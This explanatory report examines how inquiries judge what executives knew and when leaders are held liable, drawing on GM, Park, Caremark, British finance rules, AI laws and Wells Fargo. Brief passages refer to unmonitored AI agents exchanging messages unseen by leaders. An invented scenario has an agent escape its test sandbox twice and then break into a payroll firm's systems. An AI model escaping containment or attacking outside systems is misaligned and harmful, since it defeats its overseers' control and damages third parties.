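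Investigators should not assume that a boss knew everything that different employees knew between them. One team may know that agents can get online and another that nobody is monitoring the test, while no single person knows both. Open Casebook's *Enforcement of Regulations against Corporations* notes that courts have disagreed over whether such "collective knowledge" is enough to hold a company liable. Collective knowledge is not enough to show what any one executive knew. OpenAI's statement that the agents' messages were "not apparent" to certain leaders does not rule out most of these degrees of knowledge.

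### How sure should an inquiry be?

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before investigators or a court can make a finding. The usual standard in civil cases is the balance of probabilities, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than false. For some serious civil matters, American courts require clear and convincing evidence, which must show that the claim is highly probable. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. Courts generally avoid putting numbers on the two higher standards.

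The right standard of proof depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that an accusation is true, *a* the harm of acting on a false accusation, and *b* the harm of failing to act on a true one. The expected harm of acting is (1 − *p*) × *a*, and the expected harm of not acting is *p* × *b*. Acting is therefore better when *p* is greater than *a* / (*a* + *b*). If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. The English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, which would put the threshold at 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

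An inquiry can draw some lessons from weak evidence. If leaving a real fault in place is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary repair, a developer should make the repair once there is a 10 per cent chance that the fault exists. For example, it can give on-call staff a better phone list without proof that warnings failed to reach its leaders. Expensive changes, such as closing a research programme, need stronger evidence.

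An inquiry should have clear and convincing evidence before it publishes a claim that a named person knew of a danger or lied about it. Readers will remember the accusation, and the person often cannot appeal. The balance of probabilities is enough for a milder criticism, such as that a head of security left on-call staff without instructions. The higher standard gives some protection to executives who put little in writing. But if the evidence of knowledge falls short, an inquiry can still publish the decision, the post of the person who made it, and the evidence on each side.

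The balance of probabilities is also a fair standard for dismissing someone, though many American employers can legally dismiss people without proving anything. Losing a job is serious, but leaving a reckless person in charge of dangerous tests may harm other people. A company should apply the same standard to executives and engineers, whichever one it chooses. A board can also remove a chief executive for running the company badly, and it doesn't need to decide whether he knew about a particular test to do so.

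The standard of proof is simplest in a prosecution, where the law requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. An executive can therefore be acquitted and still deserve to have lost his job. An inquiry that makes a finding against him on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard, has not shown that he committed a crime.

### Which records are worth most?

As evidence of what a leader knew, the usual records rank roughly as follows:

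1. **Risk acceptances.** A named person agrees in writing to go ahead despite a stated danger. This is the best evidence because it connects knowledge with authority, although people sometimes sign standard wording without reading it.
2. **Launch approvals.** These prove who made the decision. They prove knowledge of a danger only if the attached papers described it.
3. **Minutes.** Somebody wrote them close to the time, and the others at the meeting could correct them. But they often give the conclusion without the argument, and the person who took them usually works for somebody in the room.
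4. **Budget refusals.** These show what a leader would not pay for. Refusing "two more engineers" proves little, but refusing "two more engineers, because nobody is watching the hacking tests" proves a good deal.
5. **Escalation tickets.** A ticket proves that somebody raised a warning and when. It does not prove that the leader read it, unless he replied.
6. **Messages.** Most are informal and easy to misread out of context.
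7. **Testimony.** Memories fade, and witnesses may have jobs or reputations to protect. But testimony may be the only evidence of a conversation in a corridor.

The ranking is only a starting point, because a single candid message, like the NASA manager's email about the foam, can be stronger evidence than many approvals.

### Why junior staff leave more traces

An on-call responder's work produces records almost automatically. Alarm software logs when she opened an alert, a ticket shows what she wrote about it, and the chat system keeps her questions to colleagues. The executive who decided how many responders to hire may have done so in a meeting, after reading a summary someone else wrote. He may then have told a deputy by phone, so the deputy's name is on the form.

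Executives also have more reason to be careful about what they write, since lawyers warn them that a court may read their emails. An investigator who looks mainly where documents are plentiful will therefore find many mistakes by junior staff and very few by executives, even if the executives made the worse ones. To correct for this, investigators should ask for executives' calendars, briefing papers and call records, and interview the assistants and deputies who carried out their instructions.

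Junior staff may also fail to create the most important record, a clear warning to someone senior. An article in ACC Docket, a journal for in-house lawyers, gives several reasons why young lawyers hesitate to go over their managers' heads. They don't want to raise a false alarm, they may think that telling a committee is enough, and they assume that senior people have bigger problems. These reasons would all apply to a young engineer at an AI developer in the week before a launch.

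### What does a missing record prove?

An adverse inference is a conclusion that missing evidence would have hurt the person who should have produced it. It is fair only when there is good reason to think that the record existed or should have existed, and that the person had some control over it. There should also be no likely innocent explanation, such as a chat system that deletes everything after 30 days. In American federal courts, a judge can tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only after finding that a party meant to deprive the other side of them. An internal inquiry need not be so strict, but it should be cautious about drawing this inference against an executive when the IT department lost the file.

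Probability helps to show how much a missing record should count. Suppose, using invented numbers, that before searching the files investigators think there is a 30 per cent chance that somebody warned a leader about an unsafe test. If somebody did, there is a 40 per cent chance that the investigators will find no record of it, because people often give warnings in person. If nobody did, the chance of finding no record is 95 per cent. The other 5 per cent allows for misleading records, such as a note of a warning that never reached the leader.

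The investigators search and find no record of a warning. In 1,000 cases like this one, 300 leaders would have received a warning, and 120 of those warnings would have left no record. The other 700 leaders would have received no warning, and 665 of those cases would have no record either. Investigators would therefore find no record in 785 cases, and the leader would have received a warning in 120 of them, or about 15 per cent.

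The missing record halves the probability that someone warned the leader, because a missing record is what we would expect if nobody had. An investigator who treated it as a sign of concealment would have wrongly raised the probability. If the investigators had found a record, the probability would have risen to about 84 per cent, which is enough to meet the balance of probabilities standard but probably not enough for a criminal conviction.

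A duty to record escalations can change the result in either direction. Suppose staff must log every warning they give to a leader, and they nearly always do. The chance that a real warning goes unrecorded falls from 40 to 5 per cent. If the log shows no warning, the probability that the leader was warned is then about 2 per cent, so the log is good evidence for a leader who received none. If staff ignore the duty, that probability stays at 15 per cent.

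Suppose staff must log every serious alarm and record whom they warned, or that they warned nobody. There should be an entry either way, so a missing one needs explaining. If the leader's office can edit the log, an entry may be more likely to be missing when it would have embarrassed the leader.

| Rule on records | Chance of a missing record if somebody warned the leader | Chance if nobody did | Probability of a warning, given that the record is missing |
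|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to record | 40% | 95% | 15% |
| Staff log every warning, and nearly always comply | 5% | 95% | 2% |
| Staff make an entry for every serious alarm, and the leader's office can edit it | 20% | 2% | 81% |
| The same rule, but nobody can edit the log | 2% | 2% | 30% |

An adverse inference is justified only in the third case, where a gap is ten times as likely if somebody warned the leader than if nobody did. A gap that is equally likely either way, as in the last case, does not change the probability that the leader was warned.

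Real investigators won't have exact numbers, and the starting figure of 30 per cent could be badly wrong. They should also avoid counting the same gap in the records twice. If a leader hardly ever wrote anything down, that habit accounts for both the missing email and the missing note, so the second adds very little to the first. Investigators using the method must still state how likely the gap would be if the leader were telling the truth.

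### General Motors and the ignition switches

In March 2014, General Motors (GM) asked Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor at the law firm Jenner & Block, to investigate for its board why the company had taken more than a decade to recall cars with a defective ignition switch. His investigation is one of the best-known attempts to find out what a company's leaders knew. The switch could slip out of position while a car was moving. The engine then stalled, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags would not inflate in a crash. By June 2014, GM had linked the defect to 13 deaths.

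Valukas's team held about 350 interviews with 230 witnesses in about 70 days, according to his sworn evidence at a June 2014 hearing, transcribed in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2016). He also said the team had "viewed" over 41 million documents, which would have meant nearly 600,000 a day. A month later, in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, Valukas (2014) told a Senate committee, more plausibly, that the team had "collected" them. The team also copied top executives' hard drives and checked what employees said against the documents and other witnesses' accounts.

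This checking mattered most for Raymond DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the switch in 2002 although it was far below GM's own specification. In 2006 he approved a stronger version but kept the old part number, so later investigators could not see that the switch had changed. When they asked him if it had, he said no. DeGiorgio told Valukas's team that he did not remember signing the order for the change, but his signature was on it. According to Insurance Journal's *GM Report Uncovers 11 Years of Mishandling Ignition Switch* (2014), the team concluded that "there is no question" he knew what he was approving.

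The team had much more trouble identifying anyone senior. NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) quotes Valukas as writing that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees" but that the identity of any actual decision-maker was "impenetrable". Mary Barra, who had become chief executive that January, described what employees called the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting nodded in agreement with a plan and then left with no intention of carrying it out. Another witness described a "GM salute", which meant crossing one's arms and pointing at other people. The safety consultancy Aerossurance, in *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, objects that Valukas gave no evidence that these habits were widespread. The two witnesses' descriptions also do not show who nodded at which meeting.

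### Did GM's senior executives know?

Valukas found that senior leaders, including Barra and the general counsel, Michael Millikin, went years without knowing about the switch problem. Barra testified that she heard in December 2013 that staff were studying a problem with the Chevrolet Cobalt, and learned on 31 January 2014 that it involved the ignition switch. Millikin said he first learned of the defect in the first week of February, according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 113-715*.

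Valukas also found no cover-up, but he used a narrow definition. He told the House committee that he had found no evidence that anyone deliberately withheld information they considered to be about safety. Until about 2009, GM's engineers regarded the stalls as an inconvenience to customers, so under that definition many people could have known about the stalls and not told their superiors without being part of a cover-up.

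This also makes GM's budget decisions harder to judge. Committees debated whether possible repairs were worth the money. Valukas attributed these debates, which look damning now that the deaths are known, to the engineers' failure to understand that the defect was dangerous. If he is right, the committees' refusals to fund repairs are weak evidence that anyone put money before lives, but good evidence that nobody had checked how a stall affected the airbags.

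The finding that leaders did not know rests on poor records. Aerossurance quotes Valukas as writing that many meetings had "no clear records of attendance or of what was discussed or decided". Some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed that GM's lawyers did not want them to. If nobody took notes regardless of what was said, the lack of a recorded warning neither clears the executives nor counts against them. Valukas therefore had to rely on emails, hard drives and the accounts of people who had a strong interest in saying they had not known.

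Junior staff left clearer written evidence of what they knew. In October 2005 a GM employee's Chevrolet Impala stalled when she hit a pothole. She wrote in an email that it was "a serious safety problem" and added, "I am thinking big recall." GM recalled the model in June 2014, two days before the House hearing. Her email proves that someone inside GM recognised the danger of such stalls, but not that any executive read it.

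The evidence that senior leaders should have known is stronger than the evidence that they did. Representative Jan Schakowsky pointed out at the hearing that two newspapers had written about the switch in 2005. Clarence Ditlow, head of the campaign group Center for Auto Safety (2014), complained in a letter that Valukas had left out another recall for stalling, which senior management committees approved in May 2004. If those committees accepted that a stall was dangerous in one model, their members had reason to ask about others.

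This evidence counts mainly against whoever was in charge of vehicle safety at the time. Barra said she was not involved in vehicle safety in 2004. But from 2011 she ran product development, and the staff responsible for vehicle safety reported to her directly or indirectly. By then some employees knew that airbags in Cobalts were repeatedly failing to inflate, and outside lawyers had warned the company that it might have to pay punitive damages. Barra testified that two of the managers involved never told her about the problem. To decide whether she should have known anyway, an investigator would need to see what she asked them to report.

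Strong evidence also shows that GM's leaders failed to build a channel for warnings. According to Aerossurance, the board received mostly aggregated data, and no single board committee was responsible for all vehicle safety matters. When executives considered a recall in December 2013, staff did not tell them about the deaths, and the executives took about six more weeks to act. Representative Diana DeGette rightly said that the executives' ignorance was "alarming" and did not absolve them.

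### The dismissals and the criticism

GM dismissed 15 employees. Barra told senators that some had been guilty of misconduct or incompetence, while others had not taken responsibility or acted with urgency. Those dismissed included a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior lawyer responsible for product liability cases, according to NAFUSA. The Vindicator's *Valukas’ GM faulty ignition switch report released* adds that more than half were senior legal and engineering executives. The dismissals therefore reached senior executives, but not the people who ran the company.

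Senator Richard Blumenthal called Valukas's report "the best report money can buy" because it absolved upper management (Guarino, 2014, *'Brutally tough' GM report sheds new light faulty ignition switch*). The Center for Auto Safety called it "an elaborate whitewash" (*CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*, 2014). The Center's most serious criticism was that Valukas interviewed nobody about GM's decision to use the more dangerous of the two switch designs it had in 2001. This is a real gap, because that decision came before all the later mistakes, but it does not prove that he was protecting anyone.

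Lawyers for the family of Brooke Melton, who died in a Cobalt in 2010, said documents they obtained in her case showed a cover-up, according to the ABA Journal. "The documents clearly show they knew it was a safety issue," one lawyer said. The lawyers represented one side in a lawsuit, and "they" could mean a few engineers or the whole leadership.

A writer in ACC Docket argued that Valukas had been too hard on the company's junior lawyers, whom he blamed for missing a trend in claims about the switch. The writer gives an illustrative series of yearly claims, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 10 and 12, which would be easy to miss among hundreds of other parts, some of which will show rising claims by chance. To show that the lawyers should have noticed the trend, Valukas would have had to estimate the normal number of claims and show that the increase was more than random variation, which he did not do. But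 the writer also thought that Valukas might have been too lenient with senior lawyers, who had become isolated from the people working for them.

Valukas denied exonerating anyone. He said his job was to find the facts, and that the board had to decide whether employees "to the top level" had lived up to their responsibilities. He left questions of credibility and legal guilt to officials, judges and juries. This division of work is reasonable, but it left the board to judge executives it had continued to employ, as well as its own oversight of vehicle safety.

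He also could not get some of the evidence. The supplier, Delphi, did not let him interview its employees and gave him only a limited number of documents. He never found the 2002 file that should have recorded how the switch passed its approval tests, and Delphi told him it did not have it either. The absence of such an important file is suspicious, but the file was 12 years old and either company might have lost it. Without knowing who last had it, nobody could fairly hold its absence against a particular executive.

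## When does the law hold executives and directors responsible?

An inquiry can find that an executive should have known about a danger without making the executive liable to any legal penalty. After most corporate failures, only the company pays. A few rules make leaders personally liable, but their tests differ widely. American courts can convict the head of a food company over rats in a warehouse even if the executive didn't know about them, while a director who responds to a known danger with gross negligence may owe no damages.

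### Convicting an executive who did not know

Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, American courts can convict executives of some public-welfare offences without proof that they knew about them. These offences are violations of laws that protect people from dangers they can't guard against themselves, such as contaminated food.

The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975), but the doctrine goes back to 1943. That year the Court reinstated the conviction of Joseph Dotterweich, president of a company that bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them under its own label. The Court held that the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act did not require awareness of wrongdoing, and that because a company can act only through people, anyone with "a responsible share" in the violation could be guilty. It declined to say which employees had such a share and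 left the question to juries.

John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 its inspectors found rat and mouse droppings in a Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him again. In March 1972 inspectors still found contaminated food there. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive than what they were already doing. A jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

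The Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction by six votes to three. Under its ruling, prosecutors must prove that a violation occurred, that the executive's post carried the responsibility and authority to prevent it or correct it promptly, and that the executive failed to do so. An executive can argue that he was "powerless" to act. If he offers some evidence of this, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that he had the power. The Court doubted that Park could have used this defence, noting that even if no president can watch 874 shops every day, he could still deal with elementary problems in 16 warehouses.

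Prosecutors used the Philadelphia letter to rebut Park's claim that he had reasonably trusted his staff. Mostly the same people were responsible for sanitation in both cities, and Park had known since 1970 that their system had failed. Prosecutors did not need the letter to prove the crime itself.

Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, accepted that Congress could punish negligence. He objected that the trial judge had told the jury to convict Park if he was "responsible" without explaining what the word meant. That omission is a serious weakness, because an executive who wants to obey the law needs to know how much care is enough. The majority thought the standard was demanding, but no more demanding than the public could expect of people who choose to run such businesses.

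The doctrine applies only where a statute creates an offence of this kind. Congress has not created one for testing or releasing an unsafe AI model, so prosecutors cannot use the doctrine against an AI executive merely because safeguards failed. Even where the doctrine applies, the penalties are usually light. At the time of Park's trial, a first offence carried at most a year in prison and a $1,000 fine. Judges do occasionally send executives to prison. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose company had sold eggs contaminated with salmonella.

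### Delaware's duty of oversight

OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law sets the duties their directors owe them. If directors neglect those duties, a shareholder can sue them on the company's behalf. Any damages go to the company, so the victim of an AI agent's attack gains nothing from such a suit.

In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware court held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings problems to their attention. Directors can breach this duty by not trying to set one up, or by consciously ignoring the warnings ("red flags") it produces. Either way, a shareholder who sues has to show that the directors acted in bad faith, and honest incompetence is not enough. The law firm Jones Day, in *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), repeated a well-known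 description of *Caremark* as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" on which to win.

Shareholders' chances of holding directors responsible improved after three people died in a listeria outbreak at Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream. In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Delaware's chief justice, Strine (2019), summarized the shareholder's allegations. Inspectors had reported problems at Blue Bell's plants since 2009, and in 2014 the company received ten positive tests for listeria. Managers knew, but according to the minutes the directors first discussed listeria in February 2015, two days after a recall began. The board had no food-safety committee, set aside no regular time to discuss food safety, and did not require managers to pass on safety reports.

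The lower court had dismissed the claim because it thought the shareholder was complaining about how well Blue Bell's controls worked. The Supreme Court reversed because the board itself had no system for overseeing food safety. Blue Bell's managers did report to the board on operations, but they decided whether to mention food safety. According to an article on the legal site JD Supra, the court held that *Caremark* "would be a chimera" if such reports were enough when compliance was "essential and mission critical". The parties later settled, so no trial tested the allegations.

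In 2021 a Delaware judge applied the same reasoning to Boeing, after two crashes of its 737 MAX had killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that directors heard about it when management chose to tell them, and that the board had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The judge allowed the claim against the directors to proceed, and it settled for $237.5 million, which was paid by insurers rather than the directors.

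These rulings make ignorance a poor defence for a board that never arranged for safety problems to be reported to it. Model safety is arguably as central to an AI developer as food safety was to Blue Bell, so a board that relied on the chief executive to mention safety problems would be taking a considerable legal risk.

A January 2023 ruling made it clearer that the duty of oversight applies to executives below the board. In *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, Laster (2023) held that officers owe this duty within their own areas. They must look for red flags and either deal with them or report them upwards. An officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law also cannot ignore it because it concerns another department. The defendant, David Fairhurst, had been head of human resources at McDonald's. Shareholders alleged that he had ignored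 signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed employees himself.

Five weeks later, in a second opinion, Laster (2023) dismissed the claims against the directors. They had known about the harassment, but they had responded with new training, revised policies and outside consultants. He held that a weak response, or even a grossly negligent one, is not enough to show bad faith. According to the law firm Duane Morris, he also dismissed the oversight claim against Fairhurst that month. That dismissal was procedural, because shareholders who want to sue on a company's behalf must first show that its board could not fairly decide whether to sue. The case therefore established that officers have a duty of oversight, but the court did not hold Fairhurst liable for breaching it.

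### When a manager's crime becomes the company's

British law on corporate crime starts with a crime by a person and determines when the company is also guilty, the reverse of the approach in the American food cases.

Under the old rule, a person's conduct usually counted as the company's only if that person was part of its "directing mind and will", which meant the board and perhaps a few top executives. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a supermarket advertised washing powder at a reduced price but charged a customer the full price because the manager had not noticed that the reduced packets had run out. Britain's highest court held that a shop manager was too junior to count as the company. Tesco could therefore blame him as "another person" and avoid conviction. The rule favoured large companies, whose boards are further from daily decisions.

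The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the group of people whose crimes can make a company guilty. If a senior manager commits an economic crime, such as fraud or bribery, while acting within the scope of their authority, the company is guilty as well. A senior manager is anyone who plays a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. This would include many heads of product, research or security. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contained a clause extending this rule to all offences.

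The change does not make managers liable for anything new, because a prosecutor must still prove that the manager committed the crime. The nearest British equivalent to the food cases is the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, under which a director or manager is also guilty if the company commits a safety offence with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Unlike Park's prosecutors, a British prosecutor must prove one of these failings and cannot rely on the person's authority alone.

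### Named managers in British finance

After the 2008 financial crisis, a parliamentary commission found that senior bankers had avoided responsibility by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and covered most regulated financial firms by the end of 2019, is meant to prevent this.

Regulators must approve people before they take up senior posts. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, and larger firms keep a map of how these statements fit together. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulator can act against the manager in charge of that area. It must prove that the manager failed to take the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach. Parliament abandoned an earlier version that would have required managers to prove they had taken such steps. The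 usual penalties are fines and bans, but making a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail is a separate crime.

The case of Carlos Abarca shows what "reasonable steps" can mean for a technology executive. He was chief information officer of the bank TSB in 2018, when it moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system and many customers could not use their accounts afterwards. In 2023 a regulator fined him £81,620 because he had not done enough to check a supplier's assurances that it was ready to run the system before relying on them. The regulator did not need to show that he knew the system would fail.

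### One overruled warning under four sets of rules

Suppose a developer is about to release an AI agent that does office work. The head of safety warns the chief product officer in writing that the agent has twice escaped from its test environment, and that the software to prevent this needs another month. The chief product officer replies that the launch date is fixed, and releases the agent. Within a week it breaks into a payroll company's computer systems and damages the company's records. The chief executive set the date but never heard about the warning. The board has a safety committee, but managers decide what to tell it.

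| Rules | Product chief | Chief executive | Directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible corporate officer doctrine | Not guilty, because no suitable offence exists. If Congress created one, almost certainly guilty | The same, and probably guilty under such an offence because she could have moved the date | Probably safe unless they helped to manage releases |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | Liable if he knew the danger was serious and consciously ignored it | Liable if she consciously made no effort to have safety problems reported to her | At risk if the committee received safety reports only when managers chose |
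| British senior manager test | Guilty only if he committed a crime, such as lying to customers about the escapes. The company would then be guilty too | No crime on these facts | No crime on these facts |
| A senior managers regime for AI | Probably failed to take reasonable steps | Depends on how she arranged for such disputes to reach her | At risk if they held a named post, such as chair of the safety committee |

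The results differ largely because the warning matters to a different degree under each law. Under the American doctrine, prosecutors would not need it, since the product chief's power to delay the launch would be enough. In Delaware, it would be the best evidence against him, because it proves what he knew. But if he had replied, "I've added a filter, and I think that's enough," and sincerely believed it, a court would probably find no bad faith, even if the filter was useless. A regulator applying the reasonable-steps test would ask whether he had tested the filter. In a British fraud case, the warning would matter only if it showed that he had told customers something untrue.

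The head of safety is in a better position than any of them, but she is still at some legal risk. She could argue under the American doctrine that she was powerless to stop the launch. Under Delaware law, if she was an officer, her duty to report upwards might not have ended when the product chief replied. A cautious lawyer would advise her to write to the chief executive or the board's committee as well.

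### Do the new AI rules name anyone?

The main AI laws place duties on companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier developers". Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law does not make any officer personally responsible for it.

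New York's RAISE Act came slightly closer to holding individuals responsible. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 required developers to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, but it set no personal penalty. The rewritten law, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's model more closely. Its penalties also fall on developers, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

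The EU AI Act regulates the "provider" of a general-purpose model. An individual counts as a provider only if they develop a model and put it on the market themselves, so the definition does not cover an executive of a company that does so. Providers face fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice under the Act asks developers of the most capable models to assign responsibility for severe risks to suitable executives, and oversight of those risks to a board or similar body. The company still answers to the regulator if nobody does the job.

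The White House accord of 29 September 2026 imposes no individual duties on the executives who signed it. Five chief executives signed, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Donald Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories committed their companies to the framework.

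Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes the accord's four layers: technical and operational controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The committee receives reports from the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator, and is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems. The directors on the committee therefore have a fairly clear job, but the accord contains no penalty for neglecting it.

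SB 53 and the accord could still increase leaders' legal exposure indirectly. Delaware courts have mostly applied the duty of oversight to breaches of the law, and are reluctant to punish directors for taking business risks that turn out badly. Before SB 53, directors could have argued that skipping a safety test was a business risk, but skipping it is now a breach of the law if the test is part of a framework that California requires the company to follow. Members of a board committee also can't easily claim that they saw no red flag once an auditor's report has reached them. No court has yet decided an oversight case about AI safety on these grounds.

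### Should AI developers have a senior managers regime?

The best argument for a regime like Britain's is that it identifies who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Valukas could not identify who made decisions in GM's committees, and OpenAI has not disclosed who approved the restart of its hacking tests. If either company had been required to file a statement naming the person responsible for such decisions, investigators would at least have known whom to interview first.

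It would also give that person a reason to act. A research director who may have to show a regulator that she took reasonable steps is more likely to insist on monitoring, and to put the request in writing if her superiors refuse to pay for it. Because the regulator does not have to prove knowledge or bad faith, deliberate ignorance would protect her much less than it does in Delaware. Fines and bans are easier to justify than prison for someone who was careless but meant no harm.

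The evidence that the British regime has changed behaviour is encouraging but weak. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, evaluated it in 2020, and most of the firms that responded thought it had improved conduct. But they were answering their own regulator, and banks had also changed in many other ways since the crisis.

Critics worry that managers will spend their time collecting proof of their own care. A nervous executive might demand three memos before every test, leaving the engineers who write them less time to watch the agents. In 2025 the British government announced plans to halve the regime's burden on firms, which suggests that the worry is justified. But some paperwork is worth having, such as signed risk acceptances, which also protect engineers whom an executive might later blame. A regulator could reduce the rest by judging managers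 on a few important decisions rather than the volume of their files.

The regime could also create a scapegoat. A developer might name its head of safety as responsible for "safe deployment" while the chief executive kept control of launch dates and budgets. In the invented case, the regulator would then start by investigating the person who had tried to stop the launch. She would have a good defence under the reasonable-steps test, but she might spend two years and a lot of money making it, while the people who overruled her were not under investigation. The TSB case does little to ease this worry, since Abarca was not the bank's chief executive.

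The regulator could guard against this by refusing to approve a statement that gives someone a responsibility without the power to carry it out. If the head of safety cannot delay a release, responsibility for safe releases must go in the statement of someone who can. The chief executive's statement should cover deadlines and staffing, so that a chief executive who delegates safety remains responsible for the decisions that make it harder.

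A regulator would find it harder to decide which steps are reasonable for a manager at an AI company than at a bank. Bank regulators can compare a manager with thousands of others who have done similar work for decades. Only a few companies train frontier models, they change their methods constantly, and all of them may be taking the same risks. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, which a regulator could eventually use to judge managers. But the companies would be writing the standards for their own executives, and a regulator that knew less about the technology would struggle to tell when those standards were too low.

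## Who bore the consequences after inquiries in other industries?

Senior people lost their jobs after the failures at Wells Fargo, Equifax, Boeing and Uber, so the common complaint that only junior staff are punished is too simple. Criminal charges were much rarer. Prosecutors charged one employee at each of Wells Fargo, Boeing and Uber over these events, in each case for deceiving or obstructing regulators rather than causing the failures.

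### Wells Fargo's fake accounts

Wells Fargo branch staff opened accounts for customers without their permission, mostly to meet sales goals. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees for this over five years. John Stumpf, the chief executive, blamed a few bad employees at each new sign of trouble.

Lawyers for Wells Fargo's independent directors held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents for the bank's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). The directors concluded that pressure to sell was the root cause of the misconduct, and that managers had usually dismissed the offender without asking what had led to the offence.

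The dismissals seem to have done little to stop the misconduct. In the directors' data, allegations rose fairly steadily from 2007 to the end of 2013, although the bank was dismissing people throughout, and the share of new accounts that customers put money into fell from about 90 per cent in 2005 to below 80 per cent in 2012. Both trends improved after the bank put more resources into the problem and slowed the growth of its sales goals. It made these changes at about the same time, so the figures can't show which helped more.

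Claudia Russ Anderson, the risk officer for Wells Fargo's branches, has argued that 5,300 dismissals was not many for 6,000 branches. That is about one dismissal per branch every six years. But American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that executives had taken steps that limited how many employees were flagged for misconduct, so the true rate of misconduct was probably higher.

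The bank began penalizing executives in September 2016, after it agreed to pay about $185 million in fines and the scandal became national news. Stumpf resigned the next month. In February 2017 the board dismissed Russ Anderson, the former heads of the Los Angeles and Arizona regions, and the executive who oversaw the sales goals. *Wells Fargo Has Fired and Cut Bonuses for 4 Executives* (Toh, 2017) called them "mid-level", while the directors called them senior. In April the board confirmed that it had cause to dismiss Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches. It treated other leaders more leniently because they had challenged the goals or passed on concerns.

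Wells Fargo's executives lost more than $180 million in pay, and the bank called its clawbacks "among the largest in corporate history", according to The D&O Diary (2017). Much of this was pay they had not yet received. Tolstedt, for example, lost $19 million in unvested shares and options worth about $47 million. JD Supra reports that the final $75 million came from her and Stumpf, so his part was about $28 million.

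No Wells Fargo director lost pay. According to Fortune (2017), several directors said that executives had misled them at a meeting in May 2015, and that they left it thinking the bank had dismissed only 200 to 300 people. An adviser to large shareholders recommended replacing most of the board, but shareholders re-elected every director. Bloxham (2017) argued in *Here’s How Wells Fargo’s Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers* that the directors' investigation had failed in all three of its aims: to find the root causes, prevent a repetition and restore trust.

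### How the fines shrank

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal bank regulator, took action against 11 former Wells Fargo executives. John Stumpf, the former chief executive, paid $17.5 million and accepted a ban from banking. In January 2020 the OCC announced the penalties it was seeking from five others (OCC, 2020).

| Former executive | Sought in 2020 | Ordered in January 2025 | Paid |
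|---|---|---|---|
| Carrie Tolstedt, head of the branches | $25 million | Had already settled | $17 million |
| James Strother, general counsel | $5 million | Had already settled | $3.5 million |
| Claudia Russ Anderson, risk officer for the branches | $5 million | $10 million | Nothing |
| David Julian, chief auditor | $2 million | $7 million | $100,000 |
| Paul McLinko, audit director | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $50,000 |

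Tolstedt and Strother settled early and paid 68 per cent of what the OCC had first sought from them, while the three who kept contesting their cases paid 2 per cent. The OCC maintains that all its cases were justified, and Russ Anderson says her settlement vindicates her. The settlement doesn't prove either claim, because by 2025 the OCC had new leaders and federal courts had become more hostile to agencies that try cases before their own judges.

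The executives who contested their cases also had very good lawyers, and the bank's insurance paid for them. American Banker puts the cost at many tens of millions of dollars. Few of the 5,300 dismissed branch staff could have afforded similar lawyers. Chris McNeil, the retired judge who heard the cases, thought those staff would find the auditors' fines "laughable".

Tolstedt was the only executive to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and avoided prison, according to Banking Dive.

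### Equifax and the email nobody forwarded

In 2017 hackers stole personal data on more than 140 million Americans from Equifax, a company that keeps credit records. They got in through a flaw in a program called Apache Struts. The US government had warned Equifax about the flaw in March, but the company had not fixed it.

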